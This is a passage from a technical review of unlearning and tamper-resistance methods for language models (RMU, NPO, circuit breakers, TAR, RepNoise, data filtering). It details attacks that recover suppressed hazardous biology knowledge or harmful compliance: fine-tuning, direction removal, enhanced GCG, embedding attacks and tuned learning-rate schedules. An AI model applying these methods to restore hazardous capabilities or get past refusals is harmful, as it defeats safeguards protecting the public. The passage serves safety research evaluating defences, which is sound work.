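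For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 makes the distance about ten times as large under gradient ascent. Under NPO, it adds roughly as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000. The weights still drift under NPO, but slowly enough for a developer to stop training in time.

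On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that meaningfully forgot 20 authors while largely preserving the model. Raising the retain loss weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, which surprised the researchers. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

The shrinking factor $w$ is part of the developer's loss, so it does not mask gradients from an attacker. To recover the answer, the attacker minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, whose gradient contains no $w$. The derivative with respect to the answer's logit is $-(1-p)$, which is largest in magnitude when the answer is least likely, so the attacker starts with a strong signal, at least at the output.

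### RMU and its random target

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and RMU, a method for lowering a model's score on it. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, has since become a common proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%.

RMU does not train on the model's answers at all. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer $\ell$ and $h_0(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, the loss is

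$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ is the steering coefficient. The first term moves the activations for any hazardous text towards the same point, $cu$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for harmless text (here Wikipedia articles) where they were. Both terms have a minimum of zero, so RMU avoids the unbounded loss of gradient ascent. Training changes only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, which saves memory.

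CUT, an early version of the method, compared activations for prompts telling the model that it was a novice or an expert in some subject, and steered the model's activations towards the novice direction. The later version uses a random direction instead.

RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On the larger Yi-34B, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. *The WMDP Benchmark* also reports results for linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which suggested that RMU had removed the knowledge.

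The direction $u$ is arbitrary but must stay fixed throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this with RAd, a related method. RAd reduced Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 26.5% when it used a fixed random vector. It failed to unlearn when the vector changed at every step, because each update pushed the activations in a different direction and undid the previous one.

### How the coefficient and the layer affect forgetting

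Developers have to choose $c$ and $\ell$, and a poor choice can make RMU fail. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, varied both on Zephyr-7B. A larger $c$ lowered the WMDP score further and faster, but also lowered the MMLU score more. It also made the model less confident in the words it produced and aligned the activations for hazardous text more closely with $u$. At $c = 5$ and $c = 10$, the cosine similarity between those activations and $u$ was close to 1 for most texts.

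To study the effect of layer choice, they fixed $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU to each layer from the third to the last. It worked in layers 3 to 10 but not in layers 11 to 31. Activations are longer in deeper layers. In the early layers, they started out shorter than $c$ and grew towards it during training, and the forget loss converged. In the later layers, they were already longer than $c$ and their length hardly changed, and the loss did not converge. Later layers were also less sensitive to noise added to an earlier activation, so disrupting them takes a larger $c$.

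Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed $c$ with a multiple of the original activation's length:

$$c(x) = \beta\,\|h_0(x)\|$$

With $\beta = 5$, the target is always five times as long as the original activation. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in NPO.) Compared with standard RMU, this scaling lowered the average WMDP-Bio score by 13.1% in layers 3 to 10 and by 15.6% in the later layers. At layer 7, the score fell from 28.8% to 23.7%, while MMLU fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. Developers still have to sweep over $\beta$, but they no longer need to search over $c$ separately for each layer.

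All of these scores describe the model as released. They do not tell us how the coefficient affects resistance to an attack.

### Does RMU hide its gradients from an attacker?

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a standard attack on language models that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token, tries them, and keeps the one that lowers the attack loss most. GCG had failed against RMU, and Dang and colleagues offered an explanation.

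They assumed that successful unlearning moves every hazardous activation to $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attack loss $J$ with respect to an input token $e_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}.$$

Since $c$ and $u$ are constants, changing a token cannot change $cu$. They concluded that the gradient is close to zero and uninformative, and that GCG therefore picks the wrong tokens. If they are right, RMU masks its gradients.

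However, the argument has gaps, and the study does not support it with gradient measurements. A small error can have a large derivative. The function $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10 and keeps changing sign. If $\epsilon$ behaved like that, the gradients would be erratic instead of close to zero, which would be shattering in the 2017 sense. Small gradients alone wouldn't stop GCG either, because it ranks the possible replacements, and the ranking stays the same if every derivative shrinks by the same factor. For RMU to defeat GCG through its gradients, the ranking has to become misleading.

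The assumption about $\epsilon$ is also doubtful. A cosine close to 1 shows that $u$ dominates the activation, but not that the remainder is random. For example, if the original activation is $(4, 0)$ and RMU adds 30 units in the direction $u = (0, 1)$, the result $(4, 30)$ has a cosine of 0.99 with $u$ but still has the original 4 as its first coordinate.

Later layers may still be unable to use the original signal, because the model rescales the activation to a standard length before each block. In this example, rescaling shrinks the signal to about 13% of its usual strength. The model then produces nonsense even though no information has been lost, and anyone who can remove the second coordinate can recover the original activation.

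### Recovering the knowledge

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still had hazardous knowledge after unlearning. They used the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions, one with NPO and a retain loss and one with DPO. The DPO version learned to refuse hazardous questions, as in ordinary safety training. They counted the most probable answer option as each model's answer, so that a refusal could not hide retained knowledge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

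| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The most informative result comes from fine-tuning on retain-set examples. The retain set covers subjects such as general biology and by definition excludes the hazardous material. Ten examples from it could not have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

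This attack is ordinary gradient descent on the weights, and it worked almost at once, so RMU did not mask those gradients, at least at the settings Łucki and colleagues used. Other researchers have since varied the attacker's learning rate. *The WMDP Benchmark* had not presented RMU as a defence against fine-tuning. The paper assumed an attacker without access to the weights, and its experiments had already shown that fine-tuning on the forget set could restore the knowledge.

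Removing a direction involves no gradients. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations of the original and the unlearned model on hazardous questions. They scaled this difference to a vector $d$ of length 1 and subtracted the part of every activation that lay along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

This is the same operation as deleting the second coordinate in the example above. It restored the RMU model's full score without changing any weights.

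In an earlier, informal study of RMU, removing a single direction from all layers brought the model to 54.2%, closing about 70% of the gap to the original model. This suggested that RMU mainly floods the model with removable noise, but that some of the forgetting goes deeper. The later result weakens the claim about deeper forgetting, since removing a separate direction for each layer closed the rest of the gap. It also contradicts the assumption that everything apart from $cu$ is random error, because removing the noise would then have left nothing to recover.

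Gradient masking can't explain why the linear probes failed, because a probe only reads activations. Most likely, the noise prevented later layers from computing the answer, so it wasn't in the activations for the probes to detect. Łucki and colleagues removed the noise at every layer while the model was running, which let the later layers compute the answer.

The evidence on GCG is less clear. Łucki and colleagues warned that standard GCG is sensitive to noise in the activations, so it can make noise-based unlearning look stronger than it is. Standard GCG places its text after the question, where it can't affect how the model has processed the question, and by then RMU has added its noise. Their enhanced version changed the loss and the position of the added text to stop the model from reacting to the subject from the start. Tuned on six questions, it raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio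 to 53.9%.

Successful prompts therefore existed and standard GCG missed them, which meets one of the two conditions for gradient masking. The other condition is that the gradients caused the failure. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because it changed several parts of the attack at once. The original attack may have searched in the wrong place. Finding out would require comparing the gradients of the original model and the RMU model on the same prompts.

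Recovering the scores also didn't make the RMU model a working assistant. After the enhanced attack, it could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

NPO resisted most of these methods better than RMU and DPO did, which Łucki and colleagues took as a sign of deeper unlearning. However, their NPO model scored only 52.1% on MMLU, compared with 58.1% for the original model and 57.1% for RMU. Some of the biology knowledge that nobody could recover may have been lost through this general damage to the model.

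### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers of all kinds. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but a prompt that gets past the refusal can still lead to a harmful answer. A circuit breaker is meant to disrupt the model's activations once the model begins to produce such an answer.

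They first considered RMU's loss, but found that $c$ needed extensive tuning. When they compared losses, training with a constant random target failed to converge. Using a new random target at each step worked if all its entries were positive, but not if they were centred on zero. This fits the explanation in *Beyond Forgetting*. Positive random vectors share an average direction, so the steps towards them partly point the same way, whereas vectors centred on zero have no such shared direction.

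Their preferred method, representation rerouting, needs no random vector. It makes the new activation $h_\theta$ perpendicular to the original one, $h_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = a_t \max\big(0,\, \cos(h_\theta(x_s), h_0(x_s))\big) + b_t\,\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ a harmless one. The maximum keeps the first term from falling below zero, since there is no reason to push the activations past a right angle. At the start of training, only the first term counts. The weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ then change gradually until they are equal.

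Zou and colleagues applied this at layers 10 and 20 of two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They chose the hyperparameters using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. Across ten types of test, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3. General performance fell by less than 1%. On harmful text, the activations often became much longer, as in RMU, although the loss does not control their length.

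One of the tests was an embedding attack. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attack uses gradient descent to change those numbers directly and without limit, so the result need not correspond to any real text. The attacker needs the model's weights, so the attack matters mainly for open-weight models. It succeeded on 92.1% of requests to the ordinary Mistral model and 80.4% of requests to the ordinary Llama-3. With circuit breakers, the rates were 15.7% and 9.6%.

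### The embedding attack repeated

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of these low figures because in other fields, attacks with no limit on the size of the change succeed every time. The same reasoning applied to the first tests of Defense-GAN. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack, without tuning any of them.

| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
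|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also with repeated sampling | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler first changed the optimiser. The original attack used plain gradient descent and was very sensitive to the learning rate. They kept the learning rate but used only the sign of each derivative, as PGD does. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a derivative of 0.0001, plain gradient descent changes a number by only 0.0000001, while a signed step changes it by 0.001. Signed steps help if the gradients are too small but point in a useful direction, though they would have helped little if the signs had been mostly noise.

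Schwinn and Geisler also changed the attack's starting point from the embeddings of a row of meaningless letters to those of an ordinary sentence. They did so because the original attack was already producing its target, an agreeable opening to the answer, but the model then continued with more meaningless letters. In those cases the gradients had led the attack to its target, but reaching it did not produce a harmful answer.

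The third change has little to do with gradients. Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 answers, one after every five attack steps, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. If each answer had a 15% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, at least one of the 20 would be harmful in 96% of cases. Counting this way is reasonable because a real attacker can also try repeatedly, but the rise from about 55% to 100% is not evidence about the quality of the gradients.

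The original attack's poor results are therefore better described as bad tuning than as gradient masking, and there is no evidence of shattering. The defence may still have affected the gradients. The original attack worked well on the ordinary models and poorly on the protected ones, so something about the protected models made its settings unsuitable. Perhaps their gradients were smaller, which would count as masking under Goodfellow's broad definition, but Schwinn and Geisler did not measure this. They also introduced the new optimiser and starting point together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

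The attack behind the 100% figure also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The figure therefore shows only that circuit breakers offer no special protection against an attacker who has the weights and can set the embeddings freely. Both teams called this threat unrealistically strong, although Schwinn and Geisler made an exception for open-weight models. They recommended the attack mainly as a sanity check, because a model that appears to withstand unlimited changes to its embeddings has probably not faced a competent attack.

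Resistance to real-text attacks is a separate matter. Schwinn and Geisler mentioned that other testers were finding hand-written prompts that got past circuit breakers, but gave no success rates. They also did not retest the image version of the defence. Zou and colleagues had reported that circuit breakers reduced harmful answers by 84% in a model that also accepts images, under a 1,000-step PGD attack. It is unclear whether that result also depends on the attack's settings.

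### Where these methods stand now

RMU is still widely used, mostly as a baseline. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses RMU and Adaptive RMU as its main baselines. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also uses RMU, and tunes the target layer, the layers to update and the steering coefficient separately. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for using a random direction regardless of which features of the activation carry the unwanted knowledge, and proposes a more selective version.

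In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the activations behind it, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. None of the families of gradient-based methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting. They concluded that gradient ascent takes the weights along a new path instead of retracing the original training backwards, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

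*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem with gradient ascent and NPO. Both train directly against the correct answer, which can make it so unnaturally unlikely that it can be identified in a multiple-choice question. The paper's alternative never trains on the correct answer. The model generates several answers to a sensitive question, a scoring rule favours those that differ from what the original model would have said, and the model trains on the selected answer. After many rounds, the original answer fades from its output. On three models, this gave a better balance between forgetting and general ability than gradient ascent or NPO. But the method's stated aim is to remove information from the model's outputs, a weaker goal than removing it from the weights.

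*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) may explain why ten harmless examples were enough to undo RMU. According to the paper, much of RMU's training signal lies along the principal directions of the activations, where the activations vary most, and changes along these directions are easy to reverse. Its proposed variant, RMU-MCU, removes these directions from the activation before computing the forget loss, so that training concentrates on directions in which the activations vary little. If this account is right, RMU does nearly the opposite of masking gradients from a fine-tuning attacker, because even harmless text supplies gradients that lead back to the original model.

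## Fine-tuning attacks whose result depends on the learning rate

Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples undid most of RMU's unlearning, so researchers looked for safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leading attempt, tampering attack resistance (TAR). TAR is adversarial training in which the attack simulated during training is a fine-tuning run instead of a change to an image. It withstood hundreds of attack steps in its developers' tests, but other teams then broke it with ordinary fine-tuning, in some cases by changing little more than the learning rate or its schedule.

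### How TAR trains against fine-tuning

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous biology, this first stage scrambles the activations much as RMU does, by turning them towards random vectors. The second stage repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would (the inner loop).
2. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed in the copy, and compute the gradient of that measure at the copy's weights.
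3. Use this gradient to update the original weights, together with the gradient of a retain loss on harmless text (the outer loop).

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated attack and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works there. An exact gradient would have to run back through every step of the inner loop, which is impractical for a large model. TAR therefore treats the attack's total change to the weights as a constant $\Delta$:

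$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta$$

FGSM training takes the same shortcut when it treats the change to the image as fixed.

Earlier work had used the negative of the attacker's loss as $L_{\text{TR}}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the loss was still low at later steps. They switched to a loss that falls as the copy spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next words. In the runs they plotted, with 64 inner steps and 750 outer steps, the simulated attack eventually failed at every inner step.

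TAR lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Llama-3-8B from 70.5% to 28.1%. The average score across 26 fine-tuning attacks was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also reduced accuracy more than RMU did on the MMLU subjects it was meant to preserve, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

### Two ways to make the inner attack fail

The first term of the objective depends only on the model that the inner attack produces. A model can do well on this term either because it lacks the knowledge and a short fine-tuning run cannot teach it, or because its weights are a bad starting point for that particular run.

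The one-weight loss $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$ from the first section shows how. Suppose the inner attack starts at $\theta = 1$ and takes four steps with a learning rate of 0.1. If the curvature $c$ is 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, and the attack ends at 5.06, further from the minimum than it began. If $c$ is 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99, and the attack barely moves, ending at 0.96. An outer loop that rewards any failure to reach the minimum would reward both results, even though the attack would reach the minimum in one step with a learning rate of 0.04 in the first case and 10 in the second.

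TAR draws its inner attacks from a set, which makes weights that derail an attack harder to reach, but no set covers every learning rate, schedule and optimiser. Because $\Delta$ is a constant in the update, TAR does not optimise directly for such weights, but it can still reach them, as the experiment with the earlier loss showed. In that experiment, the attacker's loss was low again after a few steps, so the model is very unlikely to have lost the knowledge.

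### RepNoise, and the same attacks run again

Representation noising (RepNoise), a 2024 method from a team led by Domenic Rosati, has no inner attack. It targets compliance with harmful requests and minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\,L_{\text{forget}} + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(p(z_\theta(x) \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first two terms are prediction losses on harmless and harmful text. The third pushes the activations $z_\theta$ for harmful text towards random noise at every layer, whereas RMU pushes them towards one fixed vector. The developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. They tested learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and acknowledged that higher rates could break the defence.

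*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) reran the developers' own attacks on the released TAR and RepNoise models, making small changes one at a time.

The first change was shuffling the training data. The RepNoise code presented the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Over five shuffled runs, the published figure fell within the range of outcomes. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model given the same attack. The TAR code requested shuffling, but a library call could silently restore a fixed order. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three rerun attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. With five seeds per attack, the most successful run of each exceeded 60%.

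Qi and colleagues then replaced RepNoise's training code, which computed the attacker's loss on the whole text, including the padding that brings short examples up to a common length. With a standard trainer that computed the loss only on the answers, the protected model became as vulnerable as the unprotected one, so part of its apparent resistance had come from how the original attack computed the loss.

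For TAR, the most revealing change was to the learning-rate schedule. One of the developers' attacks raised the rate gradually over 30 steps (a warm-up) and then held it at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Its results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decline afterwards, but kept the peak rate, the data and the total number of steps the same. The attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy in every run.

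The training curves suggest why. In the developers' attacks, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. With a 100-step warm-up, the learning rate at the fifth step is about $10^{-6}$, compared with $2 \times 10^{-5}$ without one, so early steps can do little damage. The loss in that attack fell smoothly towards zero. AdamW may have made the problem worse in the developers' attacks, since an early explosion of the gradients can shrink later steps. The released model thus resembled the one Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid, which hindered attackers only at the start of fine-tuning.

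Other runs showed that the knowledge was still in the model. Fine-tuning TAR on its retain set, which should contain nothing hazardous, restored much of its WMDP-Bio score. Fine-tuning RepNoise on only 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. The first released version of TAR scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the testers used Llama-3's normal chat format and read the full answers. A second version fixed this, but it scored 4.8% on primary-school arithmetic problems, compared with 74.4% before TAR.

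The TAR developers had themselves found an attack that largely worked. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The attack's success barely affected their headline figure at the time, an average over 28 attacks of which only two used LoRA.

### Eight models at different learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied the learning rate for RepNoise and many other defences. They trained each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. Each run lasted at most 510 steps of six questions, or three passes through the data. It stopped early if accuracy exceeded the 60% target or if the model diverged, defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text). Learning rates below $10^{-6}$ never reached the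 target, and rates above $3 \times 10^{-5}$ caused divergence.

The table gives the average number of steps over three runs, with the final accuracy in brackets. Deep Ignorance, in the last row, is a model trained on filtered data. The others are versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
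|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
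| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | not tested | not tested | 510 (47.6%) | 126 (61.8%) |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, TAR looks almost perfect, with a gain of less than two points in 510 steps. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, it reaches 60.9% in about 126 steps. RepNoise shows the same pattern on harmful requests, the task it was designed for. At $10^{-6}$, only 9.8% of its answers were harmful after 2,597 steps. At $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 61.0% were harmful after about 216 steps.

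TAR does slow the attacker down. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the attack takes about three times as many steps as on the undefended model, although the TAR model also starts 19 points lower. Another reason not to read the table too harshly is that the 60% target is well above the undefended model's own score of 48.2%. To reach it, an attack has to restore what the model used to know and also teach it something new, either facts or how to take this kind of test.

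### Why the smallest steps failed

The attacks at $10^{-6}$ may have failed because the weights did not move far enough. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most at each step, so adding up the rates over a run gives an approximate limit on the distance. With the schedule in these experiments, the limit is $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for a full run at $10^{-6}$. The successful runs against TAR at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ could cover about $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$, so distance may explain part of the difference. It can't explain the results for RMU or RepNoise, where attacks at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ succeeded within a limit of about $0.8 \times 10^{-4}$, less than a third of the limit for the failed runs. For these two models, small steps were less effective even over the same distance.

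Rosati and colleagues first checked whether the defences had increased the curvature, which would force an attacker to use small learning rates. They found no sign of this in the weight matrices, which stretched their inputs about as much as those of the undefended model. The gradients were often larger than usual at the start, but in the runs that failed, the models defended with RepNoise and NPO entered a region where the gradients were tiny and the loss stopped changing. The researchers tentatively suggest that these defences leave the loss flat in the directions that matter to the attacker, while other directions remain steep enough to limit the learning rate.

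They tested this with optimisers that estimate curvature and take longer steps where the loss is flat. AdaHessian brought RepNoise to 63% in about 65 steps and RMU to 61% in about 183, at the nominal learning rate of $10^{-6}$ where AdamW had failed. It diverged on TAR at every rate, which fits the exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues had seen. Sophia, another of these optimisers, brought TAR to 62% in about 86 steps at $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

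A second test sharpened the loss directly by rescaling some of the weights tenfold without changing the model's output. This was a mild use of the team's own method, SpecDef. RepNoise, which had survived 510 steps, failed after about 26. The undefended model also learned five times faster, which weakens this evidence because the rescaling may have acted mainly as a higher learning rate.

The researchers also averaged the gradient over more examples to reduce noise. This made little difference for most of the defences, so variation between batches was probably not the main obstacle, but the experiment does not test for shattering.

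### Models that never learned the material

All of these defences are meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed the relevant texts before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the main training data.

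They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the scientific texts that the filter was meant to exclude. The models remained resistant through 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

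The last row of the table above seems to contradict this, since the attack by Rosati and colleagues took the strongly filtered model to 61.8% in about 126 steps. But the two attacks differ in much more than the learning rate.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 305 million tokens of scientific text | 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio |
| Amount of training | 10,000 steps of 16 texts | About 126 steps of 6 questions |
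| Learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Test questions | 868 screened against guessing, and 1,076 asked without showing the options | 255 held-out questions, not screened |
| Accuracy before the attack | 34.7% on the 868 screened questions | 40.8% |

The two attacks used similar learning rates, and the one that failed ran for about 80 times as long. The difference in their data is more informative. In 126 steps, the successful attack used 756 questions, less than one pass through its training set. These questions seem unlikely to have taught the model the facts needed to answer 255 others, but they could have taught it how to exploit the test.

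A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the screened version leaves those out. If the attack had taught the filtered model to answer every such question and nothing else, its overall score would have risen to about 55%. The attacked model scored six or seven points above that, which is roughly twice the sampling error for 255 questions. Each run also stops the first time its score passes 60%, which makes a lucky high score more likely to be the final one. The model may have learned something real, but the result can be explained without much real learning.

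However, when O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with a weaker filter on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, its score on the screened questions rose by only two points. Familiarity with the format therefore doesn't help much in general. But those documents came from other tests, so the model could not learn from them the patterns in how WMDP-Bio's questions were written, and the screened questions contain fewer of those patterns to exploit.

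Rosati and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that filtering may obfuscate the gradients. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, their usual attack stalled at 47.6%, but a version that averaged the gradient over many more examples passed 60% in around 200 steps. But if each of those steps was a full update on 160 examples, the second attack processed about ten times as much data as the first, and may have done better only because it trained for longer. They did not test the lower rates because even the unfiltered version of this model learned nothing below $10^{-5}$, so the filter does not cause that limit. Scoring the attacked model on held-out screened questions would help decide between the two explanations.

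### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to one billion parameters on a filtered corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents, usually at five times the current learning rate. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps could repair the damage.

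Their measure of resistance avoids the problem of a badly chosen learning rate. For each model, they searched for the rate and schedule that needed the least text from PubMed, a medical research database, to reach the unfiltered model's loss on such text. At the largest size, the results were:

| Method | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
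| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack therefore needed about 20 times as many resources, but only three times as many for the smallest model, which has 113 million parameters. The loss on general text hardly changed, though the largest model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

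The attack still needs little data. Its 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to pretrain the largest model. These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies define success differently. A model can lower its loss on PubMed text by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. Even after a longer attack, the suppressed model did worse than the filtered one on medical questions.

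Choosing the best learning rate for each model rules out a poorly chosen rate as the reason a model resists fine-tuning. The attack could still need extra training because gradient ascent kept the model from learning medicine, or because it left weights from which medicine is slow to learn by gradient descent. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants to slow the attacker down, but it matters for any claim that the model lacks medical knowledge, because an attacker might find a faster method.

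### What dependence on the learning rate proves

If a defence holds at one learning rate and fails at another within the same budget, the first result overstated its tamper resistance. The successful attack used the same loss and backpropagation, so it also shows that the model's gradients can lead an attacker to the goal, which is evidence against gradient shattering. If the gradient changed erratically between nearby weights, steps five times as long should usually make less progress, yet TAR and RepNoise both failed when the steps were longer. Smooth gradients and an unsuitable step size explain the results better.

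Whether these cases count as gradient masking depends partly on the definition. Goodfellow's broad definition includes gradients that are too small, which would cover the flat regions in RepNoise. The exploding gradients at the start of an attack on TAR would also qualify, but only for an attacker who skips the warm-up or makes it too short. As with catastrophic overfitting, it is clearer to name the attack that the model resists than to call the model masked. Some dependence on the learning rate is also normal, since even the undefended model needed 93 steps at $10^{-6}$ and ten at $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

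Resistance at every learning rate would not prove that the knowledge is gone, because all these attacks rely on gradients, and a model with thoroughly masked gradients could resist them all. A successful attack that fine-tunes on the forget set also doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge, since the model may have learned it during the attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of whether the knowledge remained. It restored much of what TAR and RepNoise had suppressed, but had no such effect on the filtered models. None of these studies compared gradients at closely spaced weight settings, which would be necessary to show shattering.

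## Weights rescaled so that fine-tuning diverges

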